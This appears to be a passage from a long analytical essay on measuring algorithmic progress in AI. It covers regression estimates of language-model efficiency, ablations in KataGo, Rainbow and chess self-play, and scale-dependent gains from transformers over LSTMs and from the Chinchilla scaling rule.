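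The first transformers were also larger than the models they replaced. In an illustrative breakdown, Ho and colleagues attribute 83% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the transformer's larger number of parameters. This breakdown does not capture any role the transformer had in making larger models worth training.

To test whether the rate of progress changed, the team fitted separate rates before and after each of five cutoff years, from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that their data showed no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up but could not rule out a weaker one. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, quotes Besiroglu as preferring the explanation that methods improved at a roughly constant rate while compute grew faster. The result is compatible with that, but 2017 is also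 when a change caused by the transformer should appear, and there are few earlier models to compare with.

Perplexity can also fail to reflect what people care about. One participant in an online debate estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was only one or two years ahead of the Penn Treebank trend. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that benchmark. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, which perplexity doesn't measure.

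### Differences between laboratories

The formula assigns the same quality of methods to every laboratory in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, perhaps because the same engineering skill produces both, the regression attributes some of the effect of their methods to their data. More data then appears to lower the loss by more than it does, so each year's improvement seems to be worth less data, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if laboratories with better methods use less data, for example because they can release the leading model without more data.

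Whitfill simulated this using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody outside them knows.

It is also unclear whether the published estimate is too high or too low. Whitfill's one piece of evidence suggests that it is too high. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' analysis. Because the rate of progress is the slope for time divided by this exponent, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is overstated about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the gain from 2014 to 2023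 would be about threefold.

That correction is probably much too large. The experiments measured how fast loss falls towards a floor, while Ho and colleagues mostly left the floor out of their formula. Leaving it out makes both the exponent and the slope for time look smaller, so the ratio between them changes much less. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. The simulations are a better reason for doubt, because they show that even a moderate correlation can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

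### From 1.1 to 300 times a year

In 2026 Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Including their error ranges, the estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho accepted that the assumption of equal methods across laboratories was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating for his paper.

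Some of the spread comes from studies that fit a trend line to a few models with similar abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, includes an estimate of this kind. Its individual results range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. In an extreme example from Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, over a year.

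Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though he said his estimate could easily change. His main reason for believing in fast progress was that different approaches are all consistent with it. But they rely on public records of many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their data were independent. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model did much better on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, from which Ho estimated a twofold to fivefold gain a year.

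His guess of 10 includes *post-training*, everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. The 2024 study left this out, and later ones capture only part of it because companies publish little about the compute they spend on it. Ho lists estimates of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques and roughly 10 times for the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. These gains are on particular tasks, so they can't be added to a gain in perplexity. But if the largest recent improvements came from post-training, a history based on perplexity would leave them out.

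### Why a smooth estimate does not imply small steps

The formula contains a single g, so it can only describe progress at a constant yearly rate. Even if progress had come in one large jump, the regression would still return a yearly rate.

Suppose methods improve only once in nine years, by a factor of 100, exactly halfway through. Even if researchers measure each model's efficiency perfectly and the models are spread evenly over the period, the best straight line through the logarithms of efficiency corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of about 2.15 a year. The line accounts for 75% of the variation, which many people would consider a good fit. Over nine years, that growth rate gives a 1,000-fold gain, ten times the true gain.

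A scale-dependent improvement can produce the same illusion more gradually. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this explains most of the eight-month figure. Suppose developers switch once from LSTMs to transformers, whose scaling exponent is 1.2 times as large, and invent nothing afterwards. If compute grows fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 32% a year, only because the models are getting bigger. A regression that assumes both designs have the same exponent can count this growth as steady progress in methods. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest that something like this happened.

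*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises a related problem. Progress from 2020 to 2024 can be measured by how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less compute the 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. With a single g, the two answers are the same. If the value of an improvement depends on scale, they can differ greatly, and a single yearly rate averages over them.

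The data can't show which history is right. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and some predicted the left-out models almost as well as the constant rate did. When they excluded the transformers, their central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, close to the result for all models, but the interval was so wide that methods could have become worse. They acknowledge that their approach can't reliably measure the effect of individual innovations, and recommend experiments to do so.

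## What each component of a game-playing system contributes

The usual way to measure how much a single innovation contributes is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a system and tests how much worse the system performs. Game-playing programs suit this method well because two versions can play each other, which directly tests which is stronger.

### The network inside AlphaGo Zero

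AlphaGo Zero differed from the version that beat Lee Sedol in both its training method and its network. Silver and colleagues measured the network's effect by training four designs on the same games. Two used the older convolutional architecture and two used residual connections. In each pair, one design had separate policy and value networks and the other combined them.

Residual connections raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more. At computer Go's old rate of 200 points a year, gains of that size would have taken six years. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions. Part of its advantage was speed, but Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that a network with two tasks has to learn features useful for both.

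All four networks learned from games that a trained AlphaGo Zero had already played, so the experiment measured how well each design could learn from existing self-play games. If each network had generated its own training games through self-play, the weaker ones would also have produced worse games to learn from, and the differences might have been larger.

### Trading training for search

The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. When it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, its rating fell by 2,130 points to 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144, even though it searched with 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero's network played this well without search because it had been trained to imitate the results of search, so turning search off during play removes only part of what search contributed.

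*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs, with networks of different sizes, to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved copies at many points during training. On the largest board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, a program that searched 300 positions per move would need to search only 20 after ten times as much training. Ten times as much search improved play about as much as seven times as much training. The tradeoff ends at one position per move, because search can't be reduced any further.

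How much search contributes therefore depends on how much training the network has had. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points was measured at one level of training, and a network trained for longer might have gained less from search.

Between random and perfect play, strength in Hex rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Jones looked for sudden jumps, which might have marked the discovery of a key insight, and found none. Results from small boards also predicted results on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar compute scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. But these curves only show how one method's performance changes with more compute, so we can't infer from them whether the method itself developed gradually.

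### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

AlphaZero's training method required an enormous amount of computation. Facebook's version for Go, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes how KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. That is about one-fiftieth of the GPU time, and a rough count of the network's calculations gives the same ratio. KataGo won 60–64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF. It was also about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had trained for years.

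KataGo kept AlphaZero's loop and started from random play. Wu changed the details around the loop, then tested six of the changes by leaving out one at a time. Each training run in these tests lasted about two days. The last column of the table shows how many times longer KataGo took to reach the same rating without the change.

| Change | What it does | Specific to Go? | Elo lost without it | Factor |
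|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | Searches a quarter of moves deeply and the rest briefly | No | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the wasted tries from the training targets | No | 53 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Gives local parts of the network a summary of the whole board | No | 176 | 1.60 |
| Reply prediction | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | No | 74 | 1.30 |
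| Ownership and score prediction | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much they will win | Yes | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go features and shortcuts | Adds hand-made inputs, such as which stones an opponent can capture in a "ladder", and ends games sooner | Yes | 161 | 1.55 |

Mixing short and long searches helps the network learn two tasks with conflicting needs. Each game provides many positions for learning good moves but only one result for learning who is winning. Learning to judge positions therefore requires many games, which take the least computation with short searches, while learning better moves requires searches deep enough to improve on the network's own guess. KataGo plays most moves after a short search and trains only on the moves it searched deeply.

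Predicting the final owner of each point gives the network more precise feedback. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the network can learn where the mistake was from the final owner of each point, but not from the result alone. Wu suggests that the same approach could help in other fields where a result is the sum of smaller events.

Several of these refinements had precedents. Tian and Zhu had used reply prediction in darkforest, and image-recognition researchers had used something similar to global pooling.

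The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general changes account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the six together explain 56% of the fiftyfold saving, leaving a factor of about 5.5 unexplained.

Wu thinks the product is too low because several changes became more useful as training went on, and the test runs were much shorter than the full run. Global pooling, forced exploration and reply prediction made little difference early on, so their benefit seems to depend on the scale of training. Differences in hardware setup and programming probably explain some of the remaining gap.

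The ablations also left out some savings. KataGo began with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth of the final network's computation per position, and moved to larger ones as it improved. ELF ran 1,600 simulations for every move, while Wu compared mixed search lengths with runs that used at most 600. The factor of 1.37 therefore doesn't include whatever KataGo saved by searching less than ELF overall.

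Multiplying the factors assumes that the changes work independently. If two of them have partly the same effect, the product is too low, because removing either one does little harm while the other remains. The product is too high if two changes work only in combination, because removing either one loses the whole benefit, which is then counted twice. A run with all six removed would have tested the assumption, but Wu removed them one at a time.

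Despite these uncertainties, KataGo is good evidence that small and medium improvements can add up to a very large gain in efficiency. The largest of the six improvements, a factor of 1.65, accounts for only about 13% of the fiftyfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

Volunteers have continued training KataGo since 2020. In July 2026 its developers released transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, according to KataGo's website. The project began using them for self-play the next month. This added the transformer, which had replaced the LSTM in language models, as a new component of the existing self-play loop for Go.

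### What carried over to chess

Wu described four of the changes as general, but tested them only in Go. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tried some of them in chess, along with other published ways to save computation. The final training run took 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, which cost $43.20 to rent. On a rating scale based on the program Stockfish 13, the trained system scored 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. Increasing the simulations from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137 points.

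| Idea | Result in chess |
|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths, from KataGo | Dropped; short searches took 43% of the search work but supplied no main training targets |
| A learned controller that sets the length of each search in advance | Search results closer to those of a deep search, but a program 60–100 Elo points weaker |
| A learned rule that stops a search early | 14% less search, but training only 3% faster and no measurable change in strength |
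| Graph search, which shares results when different move orders reach the same position | Saved less than 0.2% of network evaluations and ran 8% slower |
| Storing network evaluations for reuse | Found a stored result about 1% of the time and saved no time |
| Starting with a small network, from KataGo | Worked repeatedly for the step from small to medium; no clear gain from a larger network |
| Forced exploration and global pooling, from KataGo | Kept, but without a full test of either one's effect on strength |

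Braun thinks mixed search lengths failed because chess games are shorter and the network was already learning to predict their results. Extra games were therefore worth less than in Go, while the short searches still took computing time. So the factor of 1.37 that Wu measured in Go does not carry over to chess, even though the technique uses nothing specific to Go.

Graph search also had different results in the two games. The Go program KataGo adopted it in 2022. In chess, different move orders often lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but the legal moves and the result can also depend on castling rights and earlier repetitions. Once Braun required these to match too, the search could share almost no positions. But that test used an untrained network, and a trained one might reach the same positions more often.

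The learned controller shows that indirect measures can be misleading. It gave more search to contested positions, as intended, and its results were closer to those of a much deeper search, but the programs trained on these results were weaker. One possible reason is that many positions got so little search that the results mostly repeated the network's original predictions.

Most of Braun's tests used a single training run or a fixed set of stored games, so small effects could be due to chance. Braun doesn't say how much of the final strength came from each component. Still, the failures suggest that not all published improvements will help in a new system.

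### Rainbow and the order of improvements

The value of an improvement also depends on which others are already present. Evidence for this comes from DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It estimates the future score that each possible action will lead to. After DeepMind introduced it in 2013, researchers published many separate improvements, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them:

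- *Double Q-learning* corrects a tendency to overestimate future scores.
- *Prioritized replay* learns more often from past experiences that the program predicted badly.
- *Dueling networks* estimate how good a situation is separately from how much each action would help.
- *Multi-step learning* uses the actual rewards from several steps (three in Rainbow) before relying on an estimate.
- *Distributional learning* predicts the range of possible future scores instead of only the average.
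- *Noisy networks* add adjustable randomness so that the program tries new actions.

Hessel and colleagues scored each program on 57 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human expert is 100%. Rainbow's median score was 223%, against 79% for DQN and 164% for the best of the earlier variants they compared. Rainbow matched DQN's best performance after 7 million of its 200 million frames of play.

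When the components were removed one at a time, the median score fell most without prioritized replay or multi-step learning. Removing distributional learning caused the next largest drop, although it made no difference during the first 40 million frames. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning had little effect on the median.

Earlier results suggested a different ranking. Adding double Q-learning to DQN raised the median score from 79% to 117%. Adding prioritized replay to that version raised it to 140%, while adding dueling networks instead raised it to 151%. Dueling networks therefore looked slightly more valuable than prioritized replay when researchers added each to DQN with double Q-learning, but much less valuable when Hessel and colleagues removed each from the full system. Some of these scores come from different papers, so the comparison is rough.

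Hessel and colleagues suggest that double Q-learning had little effect in Rainbow because distributional learning, which limits Rainbow's predictions to between −10 and 10, may already prevent overestimation. If so, double Q-learning was a real improvement, but distributional learning later made it mostly unnecessary.

The results can also change with the choice of tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites a 2021 re-examination of Rainbow arguing that smaller tasks can reveal different interactions between its components.

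Later Atari programs gained a lot from larger networks and better training settings. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a version of Rainbow with a larger network, larger training batches and other changes that came close to the original's score with a twentieth of the data. In *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), a larger network design called Impala had the biggest effect of any component, improving the average score by 142%. But the full program still scored higher on a set of five games than Rainbow with only Impala added, 7.7 to 6.3.

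### Why the loop has no factor of its own

All these ablations kept the central method. The reduced versions of KataGo still learned from their own searches, and the reduced versions of Rainbow still learned to estimate future scores. Without the self-play loop, AlphaGo Zero's network has nothing to learn from, so an experimenter who removes the loop has to supply other training data. The measured value of the loop then depends on which data replaces it.

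In one such comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves from human games. It played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. The size of the gap depends on when the two are compared, because self-play can keep producing new and better games while the collection of human games stays the same.

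This difference may not be expressible as a compute-equivalent gain, which exists only if the old method can catch up with more compute. Silver and colleagues suggest that human data may limit how well a program can play. If it does, no amount of extra training on the same games would let the old method catch up.

Ablations are biased towards a history of small improvements, because they can measure an improvement factor only for components that a system can work without. KataGo's fiftyfold saving is measured against programs that already had the loop, so it shows how much engineers can gain by refining a working method, but not how much the method itself contributed.

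## Experiments that compare LSTMs, early transformers and modern transformers

Language models allow a cleaner test of a central idea than AlphaGo Zero does, because an experimenter can replace the transformer with an LSTM and train both on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison at many sizes. They also reverted several later improvements at once, which Wu did not do with KataGo. The figures below come from the current revision of their paper, where the total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. It was 6,930-fold in the November 2025 version, and several other numbers have changed too.

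### One change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each, they reverted one component, retuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, compared with 27 for the target in the NanoGPT speedrun, so these are very weak language models.

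| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions instead of sine and cosine | 1.44 |
| Gated activations instead of ungated ones | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change reached a factor of two. The gain measured for the optimizer may partly reflect tuning, since other researchers have found settings with which plain gradient descent does almost as well as Adam. RMSNorm and the newer schedules save little compute but make training more stable, a benefit that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

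### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues then built an early-style transformer, close to the 2017 design, by reverting four refinements together (normalization, positions, activations and schedule). Multiplying the refinements' separate gains predicts a gain of 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early-style one. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the same method predicts a gain of 21.7, and they measured 7.9. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the four refinements account for the entire mismatch.

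Their explanation is that components work best with others from the same period. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so someone who tested it there would overestimate how much engines have improved. If the same is true of transformers, removing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs at the same loss give gains of 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not very far below the predicted 3.55.

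Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added improvements to a plain model instead of removing them from a finished one, and found that the gains nearly multiply. With about 50 million parameters, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84, rotary positions 1.87 and FlashAttention 1.06. Multiplying these gives 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48. With about 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80.

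The drop from 3.48 to 1.80 casts doubt on how Sanderson and colleagues classify these improvements. They call an improvement compute-dependent if it helps mostly at large scale and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They classify all three as compute-independent, yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. Some improvements may be worth less in larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend and the runs covered less than a tenth of full training.

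Sanderson and colleagues also report that two changes to attention hurt the smaller model but hurt the larger one only slightly. The two results for the larger model are doubtful because, in the same table, the larger models with these changes reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should have produced gains above 1.

### An advantage that grows with compute

In their central experiment, Gundlach and colleagues compared a plain LSTM, the early-style transformer and the modern transformer at a range of sizes. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The researchers trained all the models on the same text and tokens, and tuned the learning rates separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

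For each design they fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, while the LSTM's is clearly smaller. Five years of refinements therefore mostly shifted the transformer's curve, whereas replacing the LSTM with a transformer made the curve steeper.

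At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM. At roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues compared, it was 29 times as efficient. The second figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to match the transformer there, and the LSTM runs stopped at about 10^17.

The fitted curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, about the size of the smallest runs. A researcher who compared the two designs only at that scale would have found no reason to switch. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

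### Why different exponents make the gain grow

Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the old method and a′ × C^(−α′) for the new one. The compute-equivalent gain G then satisfies

a × (G × C)^(−α) = a′ × C^(−α′)

Solving for G gives

G = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C^(α′/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, it is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. With this formula, the gain rises from 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP to about 29 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, as expected.

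C is the transformer's compute here. If C is instead the LSTM's compute, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/α′), where the exponent is 0.28, so the gain grows 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Both formulas describe the same pair of curves, but anyone quoting a growth rate has to specify which model's compute is increasing.

### Yearly progress without new ideas

With these exponents, a one-time switch to transformers produces apparent progress of about 73% a year, compared with 32% in the earlier example. This assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, close to its historical rate, so the gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39 a year. The table assumes a tenfold gain in 2017 and no new ideas afterwards.

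| Year | Compute relative to 2017 | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 30 | 1 |
| 2021 | 280 | 89 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,750 | 267 | 1 |

Methods would seem to have become 27 times more efficient in six years if compared with the LSTM, but no more efficient if compared with the 2017 transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues assume sizes for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and calculate that their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. If mixture of experts always halves the compute a model needs, the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the yearly gain is zero. They conclude that a rate of progress in methods means little unless the model used for comparison is given. A fast rate measured against an old model also doesn't show that today's models are getting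 more efficient.

### The Chinchilla correction

The other improvement whose value grows with scale is a better division of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws and recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

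Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction instead of measuring it in new training runs. They used DeepMind's fitted formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 frontier, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 2.22. The best division of the same compute is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 2.12. With the best division, a model could reach a loss of 2.22 using 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so correcting Kaplan's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

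The same calculation gives almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 and a factor of about 7 at 10^23. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs were very large. Finding it also took many expensive runs.

This is an incremental improvement in design, because only the model's size and training time change. Some of the gain also comes from correcting a mistake that not all developers had fully made. At GPT-3's level of compute, Kaplan's rule would have given a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

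### Dividing the credit at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and divided the total gain over an LSTM into three parts. The last column gives each part's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Step | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early-style transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
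| Improvements they treat as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The third factor is about equal to 1.3 for the four refinements times 2 for mixture of experts. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, but about 80% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At the scale of the small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding rough estimates for data and other improvements they didn't test.

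Taken at face value, this is the best evidence in language modelling that progress came from a few large breakthroughs, because one change of architecture outweighs everything else combined. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a summary from the lab behind the study, suggests that much apparent progress in methods may come from growing compute rather than from many incremental innovations.

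However, the 352-fold step combines attention, residual connections, layer normalization, many layers and no recurrence, and most of these ideas are older than the transformer. The experiment measures their combined effect, but it can't show how much each one contributed.

### Extending curves far beyond the data

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, but the comparison for 2023 is at 1.3 × 10^22. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted the experiments as good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but described a similar projection in the earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTM projection extends even further. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match the early-style transformer with well-divided compute, or nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM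 run.

Over such distances, small errors in the exponents have large effects. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction, holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The shares vary much less. If the other two factors stay at 3.7 and 2.6, the step from LSTM to transformer accounts for 63% of the smaller total and 78% of the larger one, measured on a log scale.

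The gain from the four refinements may also depend somewhat on scale. The exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, differ only slightly, but if the difference is real, the combined gain would grow from 1.33 at the small scale to nearly 3 at the 2023 frontier. That would still be far smaller than the transformer's gain.

A theory published in June 2026 supports one part of this picture and casts doubt on another. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's transformers share the same scaling exponents, and that changes to their details or data affect only the coefficients. They propose general mechanisms, such as how softmax behaves once a model is confident about the next token. If they are right, changes to normalization, activations and position encodings should shift the curve without making it steeper, which is very close to what Gundlach and colleagues found.

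But Liu and Gore's theory predicts that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167, which is almost twice the one Gundlach and colleagues measured. Liu and Gore find that two families of larger transformers fit this prediction well. They think that models early in training follow shallower curves, whose exponents depend on the data. The small models may still be in that phase. If so, the exponents could change between the experiments and the frontier, for the transformer, the LSTM or both. The theory is about transformers and makes no specific prediction for LSTMs.

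The fitted curves can be checked at one intermediate scale, the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP that Google used for its smaller translation model in 2017. At that scale, they give the early-style transformer a gain of about 90 over the LSTM. But in 2018, Chen and colleagues' upgraded LSTM slightly outperformed a transformer at translation while using about 10% fewer operations per sentence. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate, 9.6, is also far below 90. Translating single sentences suits an LSTM, so the comparison isn't exact, but a ninetyfold advantage is hard to reconcile with such a close result. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used very different LSTMs.

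### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

Gundlach and colleagues sensibly took most of their LSTM settings from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). Melis and colleagues used an automatic tuner to try thousands of settings for standard LSTMs and for two newer recurrent designs that had supposedly beaten them. With equal tuning, the LSTM did better. On Penn Treebank, an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3, compared with 78.4 for a well-known LSTM of the same size from 2014. So LSTMs were improving a great deal without a change of architecture, and some newer designs had seemed better only because they were better tuned.

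The LSTM in the scaling experiment had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers and got worse results at every size. Melis and colleagues' results suggest this may not hold for larger models. On Penn Treebank, one layer did best with 10 million parameters, but four layers beat one by 1.2 points of perplexity with 24 million. That is slightly more than the 1.0 points Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference. But on a second collection of text, the deeper models were worse at both sizes.

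Other settings also favoured the transformer:

- The largest LSTM had only about 1.2 million parameters in its recurrent layer, judging by its width and vocabulary. The other 19 million were in the table that turns tokens into numbers and back. The largest transformer had about 17 million parameters in its 16 layers.
- During training, corrections could travel back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM, whereas the transformer could relate any two tokens in a passage of 128.
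- The LSTM had no attention, although most leading translation systems had added it by 2016.

Deeper LSTMs generally need techniques such as the residual connections and layer normalization in Google's translation systems to train well. A second layer may have failed in this experiment partly because it lacked such techniques. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or change the exponent.

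The experiment also leaves out two advantages of the transformer. It counts operations, which doesn't capture the LSTM's slower training, and its 128-token passages are too short to show how well the transformer handles long documents.

Earlier work suggests that a difference in exponents is unusual. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the Baidu study of scaling laws, compared architectures in translation, language modeling, images and speech, using about 50 years of GPU time. In every field where the study tried several designs, better designs lowered the loss but didn't make it fall faster with more data. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, one of the newer designs that Melis and colleagues tested, work quite differently, but the loss of both fell as D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of training text. Switching the optimizer from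 gradient descent to Adam lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent almost the same.

Hestness and colleagues didn't test any transformers, so their study doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. It suggests that most changes of architecture don't affect the exponent, and that the transformer was a rare exception. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare new designs on small amounts of data and expect the ranking to hold. That advice could have failed for the transformer, because its advantage disappears in very small models.

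It isn't clear that attention made the curve steeper. Hochreiter's group reported that its recurrent xLSTM scales better than transformers. If that is right, the plain LSTM may have scaled badly because of its small memory or lack of depth, and a better recurrent network could have closed much of the gap.

### How much did mixture of experts add?

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to test at small scale. They estimated from other studies that the technique at most halves the compute needed for training, at any scale. This estimate accounts for most of the 2.6-fold gain they attribute to improvements after the transformer and Chinchilla.

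Sanderson and colleagues give a much higher range, 7 to 11. The lower figure comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary transformer with the same number of operations per token. The higher figure comes from comparing the GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 with those for Meta's Llama 3.1. It is weak evidence about mixture of experts, because the two models also differ in their data, hardware and many other details.

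*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but the gain grows with compute in both studies. Liu and Gore expect otherwise, since they think mixture of experts should change only the coefficients of the scaling law.

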